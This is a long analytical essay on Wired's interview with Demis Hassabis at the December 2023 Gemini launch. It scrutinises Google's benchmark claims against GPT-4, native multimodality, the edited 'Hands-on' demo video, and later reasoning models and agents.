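# Wired's Interview with Demis Hassabis at the Launch of Gemini (December 2023)

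## The interview, the launch and the scores against GPT-4

*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Says Gemini Is a New Breed of AI* is a short article by Will Knight that WIRED published on 6 December 2023, the day Google announced its Gemini models. Knight based it on an interview with Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and led the Gemini project.

In the article Hassabis calls Gemini a big step towards a kind of model he had wanted for years, one that takes in the world through all the senses, as people do. He says most earlier models only approximated this by joining parts that were trained separately. Knight reads the remark as a veiled reference to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hassabis then discusses what could come next: robots with a sense of touch, software that carries out tasks on a computer, and better planning through methods from AlphaGo, the DeepMind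 program that became famous in 2016 for superhuman play at the board game Go. He says the most powerful version of Gemini is still undergoing safety tests and will be released early in 2024. Knight also describes how Google lost its lead in AI to a much smaller company and hurried to recover it.

The article does not use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence). Knight attributes the claim that Gemini beats GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to Google and does not quote Hassabis making it. The distinction is small, since the company announcement Hassabis signed that day contains the claim. A separate interview with Hassabis, by Steven Levy, appeared in WIRED in June 2025 as *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI*.

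### Google in 2023

ChatGPT and Gemini are both built on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token. This training enables them to answer questions and write. A token may be a word or part of one, and in Gemini's case it may also be a coded patch of an image. Text, images, audio and video are modalities, or kinds of data. Developers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

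At the end of 2022, Google looked like the leader in AI among the large technology companies. Then OpenAI, with fewer than 800 staff, released ChatGPT, and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, added the technology behind it to its search engine, Bing. According to WIRED, Google responded with a chatbot, Bard, and a new language model, PaLM 2. It also merged DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014, with its in-house research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. In May 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that a successor to PaLM, called Gemini, was in training. The name refers to the twinning of the two laboratories and also to the NASA project that prepared for the Moon landings.

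Gemini 1.0 came in three sizes, with Ultra the largest, Pro in the middle and Nano a small version for phones. According to *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), Bard switched to a version of Pro on 6 December, in English only, and Nano went onto one Google phone, the Pixel 8 Pro. Outside developers had to wait a week for Pro. Ultra, the model behind nearly every claim of superiority, was available only to Google and selected partners. Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* pointed out that Bard's new model was roughly on a par with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older and weaker model, and that at first it took only text. Ultra reached the public on 8 February 2024, when Google also renamed the Bard chatbot Gemini (Liedtke, 2024).

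So for two months nobody outside that circle could check Ultra's scores. The evidence for them was Google's own technical report.

### What the technical report measured

Google's *Gemini*, the report published on launch day, states that Ultra achieved the best result yet on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Ultra led on all 20 that test images, video or speech, and on 10 of the 12 that test text. The two exceptions appear to be HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and WikiLingua, a test of summarising in several languages on which Google's own PaLM 2 did better.

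Google put its result on the MMLU benchmark first. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU as a broad exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Every question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The best version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%. Three years later, Google reported 90.04% for Ultra and 87.29% for GPT-4.

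Google obtained both figures with an unusual method. The standard method shows the model five solved questions from the subject, then the new question, and takes its immediate reply. Google instead had each model answer every question 32 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer (a "chain of thought"). If enough of the 32 answers agreed, Google used the majority answer. Otherwise, it discarded all 32 and used the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability without a chain of thought. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions kept apart from the test.

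To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains on one question (75%) end in B, the rule picks B. On another question, 12 chains end in A, 11 in C, 6 in D and 3 in B. The leading answer, A, has only 37.5%, so the rule uses the model's direct answer instead. If that answer is C and C is correct, the model gets a question right that it would have missed by taking the most common answer.

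The choice of rule decides who wins. An appendix to the report gives the results with and without the fallback, and together with the main table they come to this:

| How the model answers MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt with five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most likely answer, no chain of thought | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% |
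| Majority of 32, with the fallback rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra is ahead in the last row only. GPT-4 gains nothing from the fallback, while Ultra gains five points.

A mixture of two methods scoring 84% and 85% can reach 90% if the two fail on different questions. Suppose Ultra's chains agree on 800 of 1,000 questions (these numbers are again invented). On those 800, the majority is right 760 times and the direct answer 700 times. On the other 200, the majority is right only 90 times and the direct answer 140 times. Voting alone then scores 850 and direct answers alone score 840, but the rule uses the votes for the first group and the direct answers for the second, so it scores 760 + 140 = 900. This seems at odds with the announcement, in which Pichai and Hassabis write that the new approach lets Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions". The difficult questions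 are presumably the ones on which the chains disagree, and on those the rule discards the reasoning and uses the direct answer.

The 90% score is still accurate. Google described the method in the report, applied it to GPT-4 as well, and tuned the threshold for both models. A user willing to pay for 32 answers to every question could have had that accuracy. But Google also devised the method, and it is the only one of the four under which Ultra beats GPT-4. Someone who asked each model a question just once, as people ordinarily do, had no reason to expect a more accurate answer from Ultra.

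### The margin over human experts

The announcement calls Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. Ultra scored 90.04%, which is 0.24 percentage points above the human figure of 89.8%.

The first difficulty is chance. If the questions are a sample from a larger stock of similar ones, a score $p$ on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, count 14,042 questions in the test; the original paper gives 14,079, but the difference doesn't matter here. With $p = 0.90$, the standard error is 0.25 points. Ultra's lead over the experts is about 34 questions, or one standard error, so another set of similar questions could easily have reversed it. The gaps of about 2.7 points between Ultra and GPT-4 in the first and last rows of the table are too large for chance to explain, which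 is why the method matters so much there.

The second difficulty is that no group of experts ever took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues tested untrained people recruited online, who scored 34.5%. For experts, they used the scores of exam candidates at the 95th percentile, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam, and made what they call an "educated guess" where they had no such data. These estimates average 89.8%. That was a sensible reference point in 2020, when the best models scored more than 40 points lower, but it is too imprecise for a comparison in tenths of a point.

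### The other text benchmarks and the problem of leaked questions

Elsewhere the margins over GPT-4 were mostly small. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, Ultra scored 53.2% and GPT-4 52.9%. On 150 newer competition questions from 2022 and 2023, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 30%, a difference of three questions. The clearest lead on text was on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, where Ultra scored 74.4% and GPT-4 67.0%. On the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, Ultra scored 94.4% and GPT-4 92.0%, but only Ultra's score came from a majority vote over 32 answers.

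On HellaSwag, Ultra scored 87.8% against GPT-4's 95.3%. Google then gave Ultra a hundred extra training steps on web pages that match HellaSwag's practice questions, and its score rose to 96.0%. The two Ultra scores are not strictly comparable, because the second test's prompt had one solved example instead of ten. GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the one-example format. Ultra's gain of about eight points was larger than its lead over GPT-4 on any text benchmark in the report's main table.

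Google concluded that such scores depend on what is in the training data, and called for benchmarks with no leaked questions. It had tried to keep test questions out of its own training data, and withheld its results on another benchmark, LAMBADA, after finding problems. The HellaSwag passage could be read as a hint that GPT-4's high score there was partly due to exposure. That may be right, but OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, and Google described its own only in general terms, as web documents, books, code, images, audio and video.

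Academics including Percy Liang and Emily Bender, in *MIT Technology Review*, and Michael Madden, in The Conversation, objected at the time that benchmark scores are hard to interpret without knowing the training data. The objection applies especially to MMLU, because students collected its questions from freely available web pages, and language models get much of their text from the web.

### Replies from Microsoft and from independent testers

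Commentators soon noted that Gemini's lead over GPT-4 was narrow. MIT Technology Review's *Google Deepmind's new Gemini model looks amazing* called the margins thin. In *Hot take on Google's Gemini and GPT-4*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, judged that Gemini had matched or slightly exceeded GPT-4 but not greatly surpassed it. He wondered whether the whole approach was nearing a plateau. When Ultra came out in February, Fortune (2024) still described it as "marginally superior", based on self-reported results.

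Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in GPT-4, replied within about a week. Its *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 scored 90.10% on MMLU, just above Ultra's 90.04%. Microsoft's researchers started from Medprompt, a prompting method they had developed for medical questions, which combines several answers to each question. GPT-4 reached 89.1% with five calls to the model per question and 89.56% with twenty. The researchers gained the last half point by adding simpler prompts and using GPT-4's confidence to choose which kind of answer to use. Microsoft notes that Google's team had used a related idea. The final version also needed confidence scores that OpenAI did not yet offer to outsiders, so few people could have repeated the result at the time.

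The difference between 90.10% and 90.04% is about eight questions and means nothing by itself. The rest of Microsoft's comparison is more damaging to Google's claim:

| Text benchmark | Ultra, per Google | GPT-4, per Google | GPT-4, per Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 90.04 | 87.29 | 90.10 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.4 | 92.0 | 95.27 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 53.2 | 52.9 | 68.42 |
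| BIG-Bench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 83.6 | 83.1 | 89.0 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 74.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Natural2Code (Python, unpublished questions) | 74.9 | 73.9 | – |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 82.4 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.3 (Google's figure) |
| WMT23 (translation) | 74.4 | 73.8 | – |

On MATH and HumanEval, Microsoft used plain prompts with no solved examples, and GPT-4 still beat Ultra by more than 13 points. Microsoft's chart labels its model GPT-4-1106, which OpenAI released in November 2023, while Google took some of its GPT-4 figures, including the 67.0% on HumanEval, from already published results. Part of the gain could therefore come from the newer model rather than better prompting. This hardly mattered to a customer choosing between GPT-4 and Ultra in December 2023, because only the newer GPT-4 was on sale.

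Neither company was neutral. Akter and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the first detailed outside comparison between 11 and 22 December, using identical prompts for every model and making their code public. They could not test Ultra, so they tested Pro, the model people had access to. They found it slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on every English task and far behind GPT-4 Turbo. On MMLU with five examples, Pro scored 65.22%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 67.75% and GPT-4 Turbo 80.48%. Google's report had put Pro ahead of GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark, by 71.8% to 70%.

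The testers found that Pro chose option D far too often, which suggests that it had little training on multiple-choice questions. It also lost track of who held which object when people in a puzzle swapped them. Chain of thought lowered its MMLU score to 62.09%, whereas Google reported 79.13% for Pro with eight chains and the fallback rule. The testers switched off Google's safety filters for the main results. The filters would have lowered Pro's scores further, because with them on it answered only 28% of the questions on human sexuality. Pro did best at translation. In languages where it did not refuse to answer, it did a little better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

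Their results also bear indirectly on Ultra. Using the same five-example method, they scored Pro more than six points lower than Google had, and they attributed the gap to sensitivity to the exact prompt. That gap is more than twice Ultra's headline lead over GPT-4.

### MMLU since the launch

By mid-2024 the leading models of several companies scored around 88% on MMLU, and the benchmark no longer separated them well, partly because some of its questions were faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024, revised January 2025), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. From this sample they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions have no correct option or more than one, and others refer to a missing equation. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and roughly a third had a wrong answer in the key.

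At that rate, about 900 of the test's 14,042 questions are faulty, while 34 questions separated Ultra from the human-expert figure. A model that knew every subject perfectly would still lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong. The errors also affect comparisons between models. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to a tie for first, and its score went from 57% to 93%. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model would probably not reach the key's wrong answers by reasoning, and the paper suggests that those models may have memorised the answers in training.

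By 2025, developers had begun to replace MMLU with harder tests. One of them, Humanity's Last Exam, came out that January with 2,500 questions from specialists around the world. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the MMLU paper, helped create it. He has said that the idea followed a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought the existing benchmarks were too easy.

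## Native multimodality

In the WIRED interview, Hassabis accepts that stitching together separately trained parts works for some tasks, but says it rules out deep reasoning across modalities. Pichai and Hassabis make a milder claim in the company announcement. They call stitching "the standard approach" and write that such models can be good at describing images but "struggle with more conceptual and complex reasoning". A single stitched model that reasons well about pictures would refute what Hassabis told WIRED. The milder claim is harder to test because it requires comparing two models that differ only in their training.

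### Training history and architecture

Developers usually make a stitched model by adding a connection between a finished language model and a finished image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and then training that connection. They make a natively multimodal model by training it on several modalities together from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines a native model as one that learns all its modalities simultaneously and from scratch, without any pretrained language model or vision encoder.

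"Native" and "stitched" describe how a model was trained, not its architecture. In an early-fusion architecture, image patches go almost directly into the network that also processes the text, while in a late-fusion architecture a dedicated encoder processes the image first. Stitched models normally use late fusion, but a late-fusion model can still be native if its developers trained the encoder and the language network together from scratch. Much of the published evidence comes from comparisons of architectures, so it bears only indirectly on Hassabis's claim.

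### How Gemini 1.0 handles mixed input

In one example from Google's technical report, Gemini gets a photo of a student's handwritten solution to a physics problem about a skier on a slope and has to find the mistake. The written request becomes text tokens, the photo becomes image tokens, and both go into one sequence, which can hold 32,768 tokens. A video enters the same way, as a series of still frames, and the user can put text or sound between them. Gemini can also accept images at different resolutions, so it can use more computation on tasks that depend on fine detail.

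The sequence then passes through a transformer, the standard network design for language models. In each layer, the network can use earlier tokens to process the current one. When Gemini writes about the slope in its answer, it can use the image tokens for the drawing without first turning the drawing into a description. Google trained this network jointly on text, images, audio and video.

Gemini outputs pictures using discrete image tokens. A coding system divides a picture into pieces and replaces each piece with the closest match from a fixed list of codes. The model can then produce a picture much as it produces a sentence, by predicting one code after another, and a decoder turns the codes back into pixels. The public could not try this feature at launch. Chen (2023) wrote in *How it's Made*, on Google's developer blog, that it would not be ready in the first version.

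### Four cases near the boundary

DeepMind had itself built a well-known stitched model. For *Flamingo* (2022), Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues froze a pretrained vision encoder and a 70-billion-parameter language model, so that further training could not change them. A small new network compresses the encoder's output for any image or video into 64 visual tokens. New layers, placed between those of the language model, let it use these tokens. *Flamingo* multiplies each new layer's output by $\tanh(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ starts at zero. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the new layers contribute nothing at first, and training begins from the language model's original behaviour.

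With 32 solved examples per task, Flamingo beat the best specially trained models on 6 of 16 tests. Alayrac and colleagues also tried alternatives on a smaller version, which kept its pretrained language model frozen and scored 70.7 overall. The score fell to 57.8 when they trained the language part from scratch, and to 62.7 when they started from the pretrained model but let it change. Stitching did clearly better, but the comparison favoured it, because the version trained from scratch had one short run in which to learn language, while the frozen model had already learned it from a huge collection of text.

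Gato, another DeepMind model, was native 19 months before Gemini. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a single network of 1.2 billion parameters on text, images and recorded actions such as button presses. They turned each training example into one sequence $s_1,\dots,s_L$ and minimised

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L} m(l)\,\log p(s_l \mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1}),$$

where $m(l)$ is 1 if token $l$ is text or an action and 0 otherwise. Because of the zeros, Gato never learns to predict an image. It uses images only as context for words and actions, as Flamingo uses them only as context for words. Gato doesn't contradict Hassabis, who spoke of most earlier models. It is also too small to tell us much about deep reasoning, and only about 15% of its training data was text or captioned images.

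Knight read the stitching remark as aimed at OpenAI, but it is unclear whether it fits GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model first learned to predict the next word from "a large dataset of text and image data". This could describe joint training from the start, or training a language model on text and adding images later, and OpenAI has not disclosed which it did. The remark fits ChatGPT as a product better, because in late 2023 ChatGPT used one separate model to transcribe speech and another, DALL-E 3, to draw pictures. Chen makes the same contrast, writing that Gemini is "not just passing an instruction to a separate text-to-image model".

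Gemini 1.0 only partly qualifies as natively multimodal under the strict definition, because it receives audio as features from the Universal Speech Model, which Google developed separately. Google says these features keep nuances that a plain transcript loses. That is a sensible reason for using them, but it implies that a separately developed component can pass on enough information if it is connected well.

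### Why stitching might limit reasoning

Hassabis doesn't explain why stitching should prevent deep reasoning. The likely argument is that stitching loses information where the parts meet, that deep reasoning across modalities needs this information, and that joint training keeps it.

The first premise is partly right. Developers often train image encoders by rewarding them for matching each picture to its caption. If the caption is "bar chart of quarterly sales", recording the height of the third bar does not help the encoder match the picture to it, and the language model cannot recover a number it never received. But native models compress their input too, and the loss here comes from the encoder's training goal and its narrow connection to the language model. Developers can change both without training everything together from the start.

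Whether the lost information matters depends on the question. To tell whether a speaker is being sarcastic, a model needs the tone of voice, so a transcript isn't enough. But in the skier problem, once a model has read the handwriting and the drawing correctly, finding the wrong step is a task for a language model. Stitching would rule out deep reasoning altogether only if such reasoning always depended on details that the connection drops, which seems unlikely.

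As for the third premise, joint training lets a network keep the details but doesn't force it to. Training preserves whatever helps reduce the loss. Gato's loss is computed only on words and actions, so training doesn't push it to keep visual details that never affect either. Experiments would have to show how much joint training helps in practice.

### The image scores at launch

Google's main evidence was MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions that include images. The technical report gives Ultra 62.4% and puts its lead over the previous best model, GPT-4V, at more than five points. Ultra's score comes from a majority vote over 32 answers per question, while GPT-4V's 56.8% comes from one. With one answer per question, Ultra scored 59.4%, a lead of 2.6 points. Pichai and Hassabis used the 59.4% figure in the announcement.

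The part of MMMU that Google used has 900 questions:

| Discipline | Questions | Ultra, one answer | GPT-4V, one answer | Ultra, majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design | 120 | 70.0% | 65.8% | 74.2% |
| Business | 150 | 56.7% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Science | 150 | 48.0% | 54.7% | 49.3% |
| Health and medicine | 150 | 67.3% | 64.7% | 71.3% |
| Humanities and social science | 120 | 78.3% | 72.5% | 78.3% |
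| Technology and engineering | 210 | 47.1% | 36.7% | 53.0% |
| Overall | 900 | 59.4% | 56.8% | 62.4% |

Google states that Ultra won in five of the six disciplines, which is true under majority voting. With one answer per question, GPT-4V wins in business as well as science, where it leads by nearly seven points. The overall scores convert to about 535 right answers for Ultra and 511 for GPT-4V. Technology and engineering accounts for 22 of the 24 questions in Ultra's lead, and on the other 690 questions the two models were nearly tied at 436 to 434. The overall lead is also only a little more than one standard error, which is about 2.3 points if we treat the two scores as independent.

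Ultra beat GPT-4V on the seven other image tests in the same comparison, by between 0.6 and 5.2 points. The largest gaps were on reading text in infographics and photographs, where one would expect a weak connection between encoder and language model to hurt. Ultra scored below PaLI-X on two tests, with 77.8% against 86.1% on VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and 79.5% against 81.4% on AI2D (science diagrams). Google had built PaLI-X from a pretrained vision model and a pretrained language model, then fine-tuned it for each test. Google points out that Ultra had no such fine-tuning, so the comparison is unequal. Flamingo, after fine-tuning, also beat Ultra on VQAv2, with 82.0%, but it reached only 57.1% on TextVQA, the test of reading text in photographs, where Ultra scored 82.3%.

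These scores don't isolate the effect of native training, because the models also differ in size, data and age. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-4V was built.

### The "Hands-on with Gemini" video

Most people first encountered native multimodality through a video that Google released with the models. In the video, a person draws, plays with objects and talks, and Gemini appears to watch and answer aloud in real time. TechCrunch reported that the video had a million views within about a day.

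Parmy Olson of Bloomberg then reported that the exchange had not happened in real time or by voice. In the passage that OSnews quoted, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Chen's blog post, which Google published on the same day as the video, contains many of the prompts. TechCrunch and the BBC, in *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, compared them with what viewers saw:

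| Scene | What the video appears to show | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | Gemini recognises the game from silent gestures | Showed images of all three gestures together and added "Hint: it's a game" |
| Planets | Gemini corrects the order of three drawings when asked if it is right | Also told Gemini to consider the distance from the sun |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows a hidden ball as the cups move | Stated where the ball started, showed stills of the swaps and gave two solved examples |
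| Rubber duck | Gemini works out the material when the duck squeaks | Showed a still image and described the squeak in text |
| Map game | Gemini invents a guessing game | Wrote the rules and gave examples of right and wrong guesses |

The blog post includes some less flattering results. Shown the closed fist by itself, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. In the cup game, it sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

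Google had partly disclosed the editing. The law firm Kelley Drye noted that the video opens with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". Google also stated that it had reduced the delays, and linked to Chen's post, in the description below the video, but viewers had to click "more" to see this. TechCrunch still called the demonstration fake because the interactions in it never took place in that form. Some Google employees also complained that the video gave an unrealistic picture of how easily Gemini produced such results, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023).

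Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like". Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of Bard, went further, saying, "The video is completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Nobody has shown that Google invented the outputs. The claim about the prompts is harder to accept, because the blog post's wording differs from the spoken words in several scenes. Vinyals did post another run in which Gemini ordered the planets without the hint about the sun, although he had first told it that it was an expert on planets.

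In September 2024, after an inquiry by a US advertising watchdog, Google agreed to unlist the video, so it no longer appears in search results. It is still viewable alongside the blog post. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) notes that the watchdog did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

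Even if every output is authentic, the video is poor evidence for native multimodality. Gemini received still images and text, which Flamingo could already accept in 2022. The Decoder made a similar point about GPT-4V. A conversation that actually used live video and sound would have been a much better test.

### Experiments that compare the methods

Shukor and colleagues, at Apple and Sorbonne University, trained 457 models in 2025, most of them with between 0.3 and 4 billion parameters. Their main comparison is between early and late fusion, with both kinds trained from scratch. They measured the loss on unseen data, which is lower when a model predicts better, and fitted a power law to the best result at each level of computing effort $C$:

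$$L \propto C^{-0.049}$$

By this law, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%. The exponent was almost the same for both architectures (0.0492 for early fusion and 0.0494 for late). Early fusion did slightly better in small models and needed fewer parameters, which makes a model cheaper to run. Every model in the comparison was native, so the results don't show how native training compares with stitching.

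A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on Hassabis's claim. Shukor and colleagues took a language model with about a billion parameters, already trained on more than two trillion tokens of text, and continued its training on images and text. They compared it with a native model trained from scratch. The native model caught up on captioned images after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images. They conclude that native training could be more efficient once the original text training is counted, though a company that already has a good language model may see it differently. The experiment gives no evidence that starting with text alone limits how good a model can become.

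Two studies from autumn 2026 compare training the parts separately with training them together. *Uni-LaDiR* (2026) tests a system in which an encoder feeds a second network that does the reasoning. The researchers either trained the encoder first and then froze it, or trained both networks together. Joint training improved the average over six benchmarks by 12.7%. This is the most direct support for Hassabis, though the system's unusual design differs a good deal from Gemini's.

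*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) helps to explain where the harm comes from. When the researchers trained the language network from scratch, a ready-made image encoder did as well as one trained alongside it. When they started from a pretrained language model, the ready-made encoder fell behind, mostly on reading text, interpreting charts and answering questions that depend heavily on the picture. The measurable harm therefore came from combining two ready-made parts. The researchers suspect that the ready-made encoder misses fine detail, and that a language model already trained to rely on text is slow to correct for this. Training a new encoder on top of the pretrained language model largely avoided the problem, though the resulting model would still count as stitched under the strict definition.

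Other work from 2026 tests whether training on images improves a model's performance on tasks without them. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on the same 250 billion tokens of text, with or without up to 75 billion additional tokens of multimodal data. The average score on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, but the models trained on images did better on mazes and maps described only in words, and their advantage grew with model size. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they trained models with and without the visual content of their data. The gains were most lasting in navigation and in tracking where objects are, and less consistent in geometry and physical common sense. These results support the idea behind Gemini that learning from several senses gives a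 model something text does not. Neither study includes a stitched model, though, so one with enough training on images might gain as much.

All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose makers publish little about their design. Adding vision to a finished language model is still common. OpenAI described GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as a single network trained end to end on text, images and audio. Google has kept the term "natively multimodal" for later Gemini models. Meta also used the term when it announced Llama 4 in April 2025, and said in the same announcement that it had trained the model's vision encoder separately, alongside a frozen Llama model.

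## Robots, agents and planning as the next steps

In the WIRED interview, Hassabis presents Gemini's handling of images and sound as a step toward robots and better software agents. He says Google DeepMind is exploring robots that run on models like Gemini, and that a truly multimodal model would also have a sense of touch. He expects a model that reasons better about what it sees to make a better software agent, one that uses a computer and the internet much as a person does. He also says the company is preparing "some interesting innovations" for later versions of Gemini, which Knight links to reinforcement learning and AlphaGo. Hassabis predicts "a lot of rapid advancements next year" but gives no dates for specific projects.

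The discussion mixes grounding, agents, planning and AGI, which are easy to confuse. Grounding links a model's words to the physical world through perception or action. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, on a computer or in the world. Planning means working out a sequence of actions in advance by considering where each would lead. AlphaGo plans well but has no grounding, because it receives a Go position as a grid of symbols. A model that captions photographs has some grounding but does no planning. A program that repairs software from a command line is an agent, and it may plan well without receiving any images. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which would need far more than any one of these.

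### What became of the AlphaGo idea

Six months before the launch, Hassabis had described the AlphaGo connection as part of Gemini itself. He told Knight in WIRED's *Google DeepMind’s CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT* (2023) that the new model would combine some of AlphaGo's strengths with the fluency of large language models. The article described Gemini as a model that works with text and said the AlphaGo techniques might give it new abilities such as planning. By December, multimodality was presented as the achievement, and the AlphaGo techniques were left for future versions.

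AlphaGo relied mainly on reinforcement learning and tree search. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, the program played huge numbers of games against itself and adjusted its networks towards the moves that won. During a game, it used tree search to look many moves ahead, guided by one network that suggested promising moves and another that estimated the chance of winning from the resulting positions.

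Google used some reinforcement learning in Gemini 1.0 to tune its answers to human ratings, as most chatbot developers did, but a rater's approval is a much vaguer signal than a won game. The closest thing to search at the launch was AlphaCode 2, a separate system for programming contests that used Gemini to write a very large number of candidate programs and then filtered them. According to Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, Google estimated that AlphaCode 2 beat 85% of human contestants, compared with 54% for the first AlphaCode. Neither the tuning nor AlphaCode 2 gave the public version of Gemini the planning ability Hassabis had talked about in June.

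### Reasoning models

Developers later found a more direct way to apply reinforcement learning to language models. They give the model a problem $x$ with a known answer and let it write a chain of thought and a solution, together called $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected reward:

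$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over everything it could write in reply to $x$. Suppose the model tries one problem eight times and succeeds twice, so its average reward is 0.25. In one common version of the method, each successful attempt then gets a score of $1-0.25=0.75$ and each failure gets $-0.25$. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failures less likely, in proportion to these scores. Over many problems, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach, without anyone having to write out the reasoning for it to copy. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

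OpenAI released the first model of this kind, a preview of o1, in September 2024. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI reported that with one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a US competition for strong school mathematicians, while GPT-4o, its ordinary model, solved 12%.

Google's most AlphaGo-like result of 2024 came from AlphaProof, a system separate from Gemini that used both reinforcement learning and search. A version of Gemini had helped to prepare its training problems. In July, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, equivalent to a silver medal. But people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the system took up to three days on some of them. In December 2024, Google released an experimental Gemini model that reasoned before answering. Gemini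 2.5 Pro made this a standard part of Google's main model in March 2025, and Google confirmed in the model's technical report that it had used reinforcement learning. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini with a mode called Deep Think scored 35 points at the Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours.

Hassabis was right about the method and slightly early about the date, at least for Gemini. His prediction about 2024 was vague enough that almost any progress would have satisfied it. Tree search has had less success in general language models. In its report on the R1 reasoning model (January 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek says it tried an AlphaGo-style search but could not make it work at scale, partly because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game. Deep Think explores several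 lines of thought in parallel, which is a kind of search, but Google has not published enough detail to show how closely it resembles AlphaGo's.

### Whether an agent has to see

The day before the launch, Hassabis also gave an interview to Casey Newton of Platformer, who asked whether Gemini could become an agent that makes reservations. Hassabis replied that agents and planning were part of DeepMind's heritage, but called multimodality "a prerequisite to the planning and interacting stage", because a robot has to make sense of its surroundings before it can act usefully, and a digital agent has to understand the user interface in front of it. He also said that AGI-level systems would need planning and longer context windows (the amount of material a model can take in at once), among other abilities that current systems lacked.

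It is hard to dispute that an agent must understand its environment, but that environment is not always multimodal. A robot's environment is multimodal, and an online shopper's usually is, but a programmer works largely with files, commands and error messages, which are all text.

Models without vision have since done well at mathematics and coding. DeepSeek's R1 could not accept images, yet it roughly matched o1 on competition mathematics. Kimi K2, a text-only model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, fixed 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source software. Fixing them requires an agent to find the relevant code, change it and run tests, often over dozens of steps. These results show that planning and acting do not always require multimodality, though an agent may still need to perceive whatever its particular task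 requires.

Agents that operate ordinary computer screens are a fairer test of what Hassabis told WIRED. Xie and colleagues (2024) built *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 such tasks, of which people could complete about 72%. GPT-4 completed about 12% when given a text description of the screen, but the version with vision completed about 5% when given only screenshots. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% from screenshots alone. Better visual reasoning probably explains part of the improvement, though Anthropic had also trained the model specifically to use computers.

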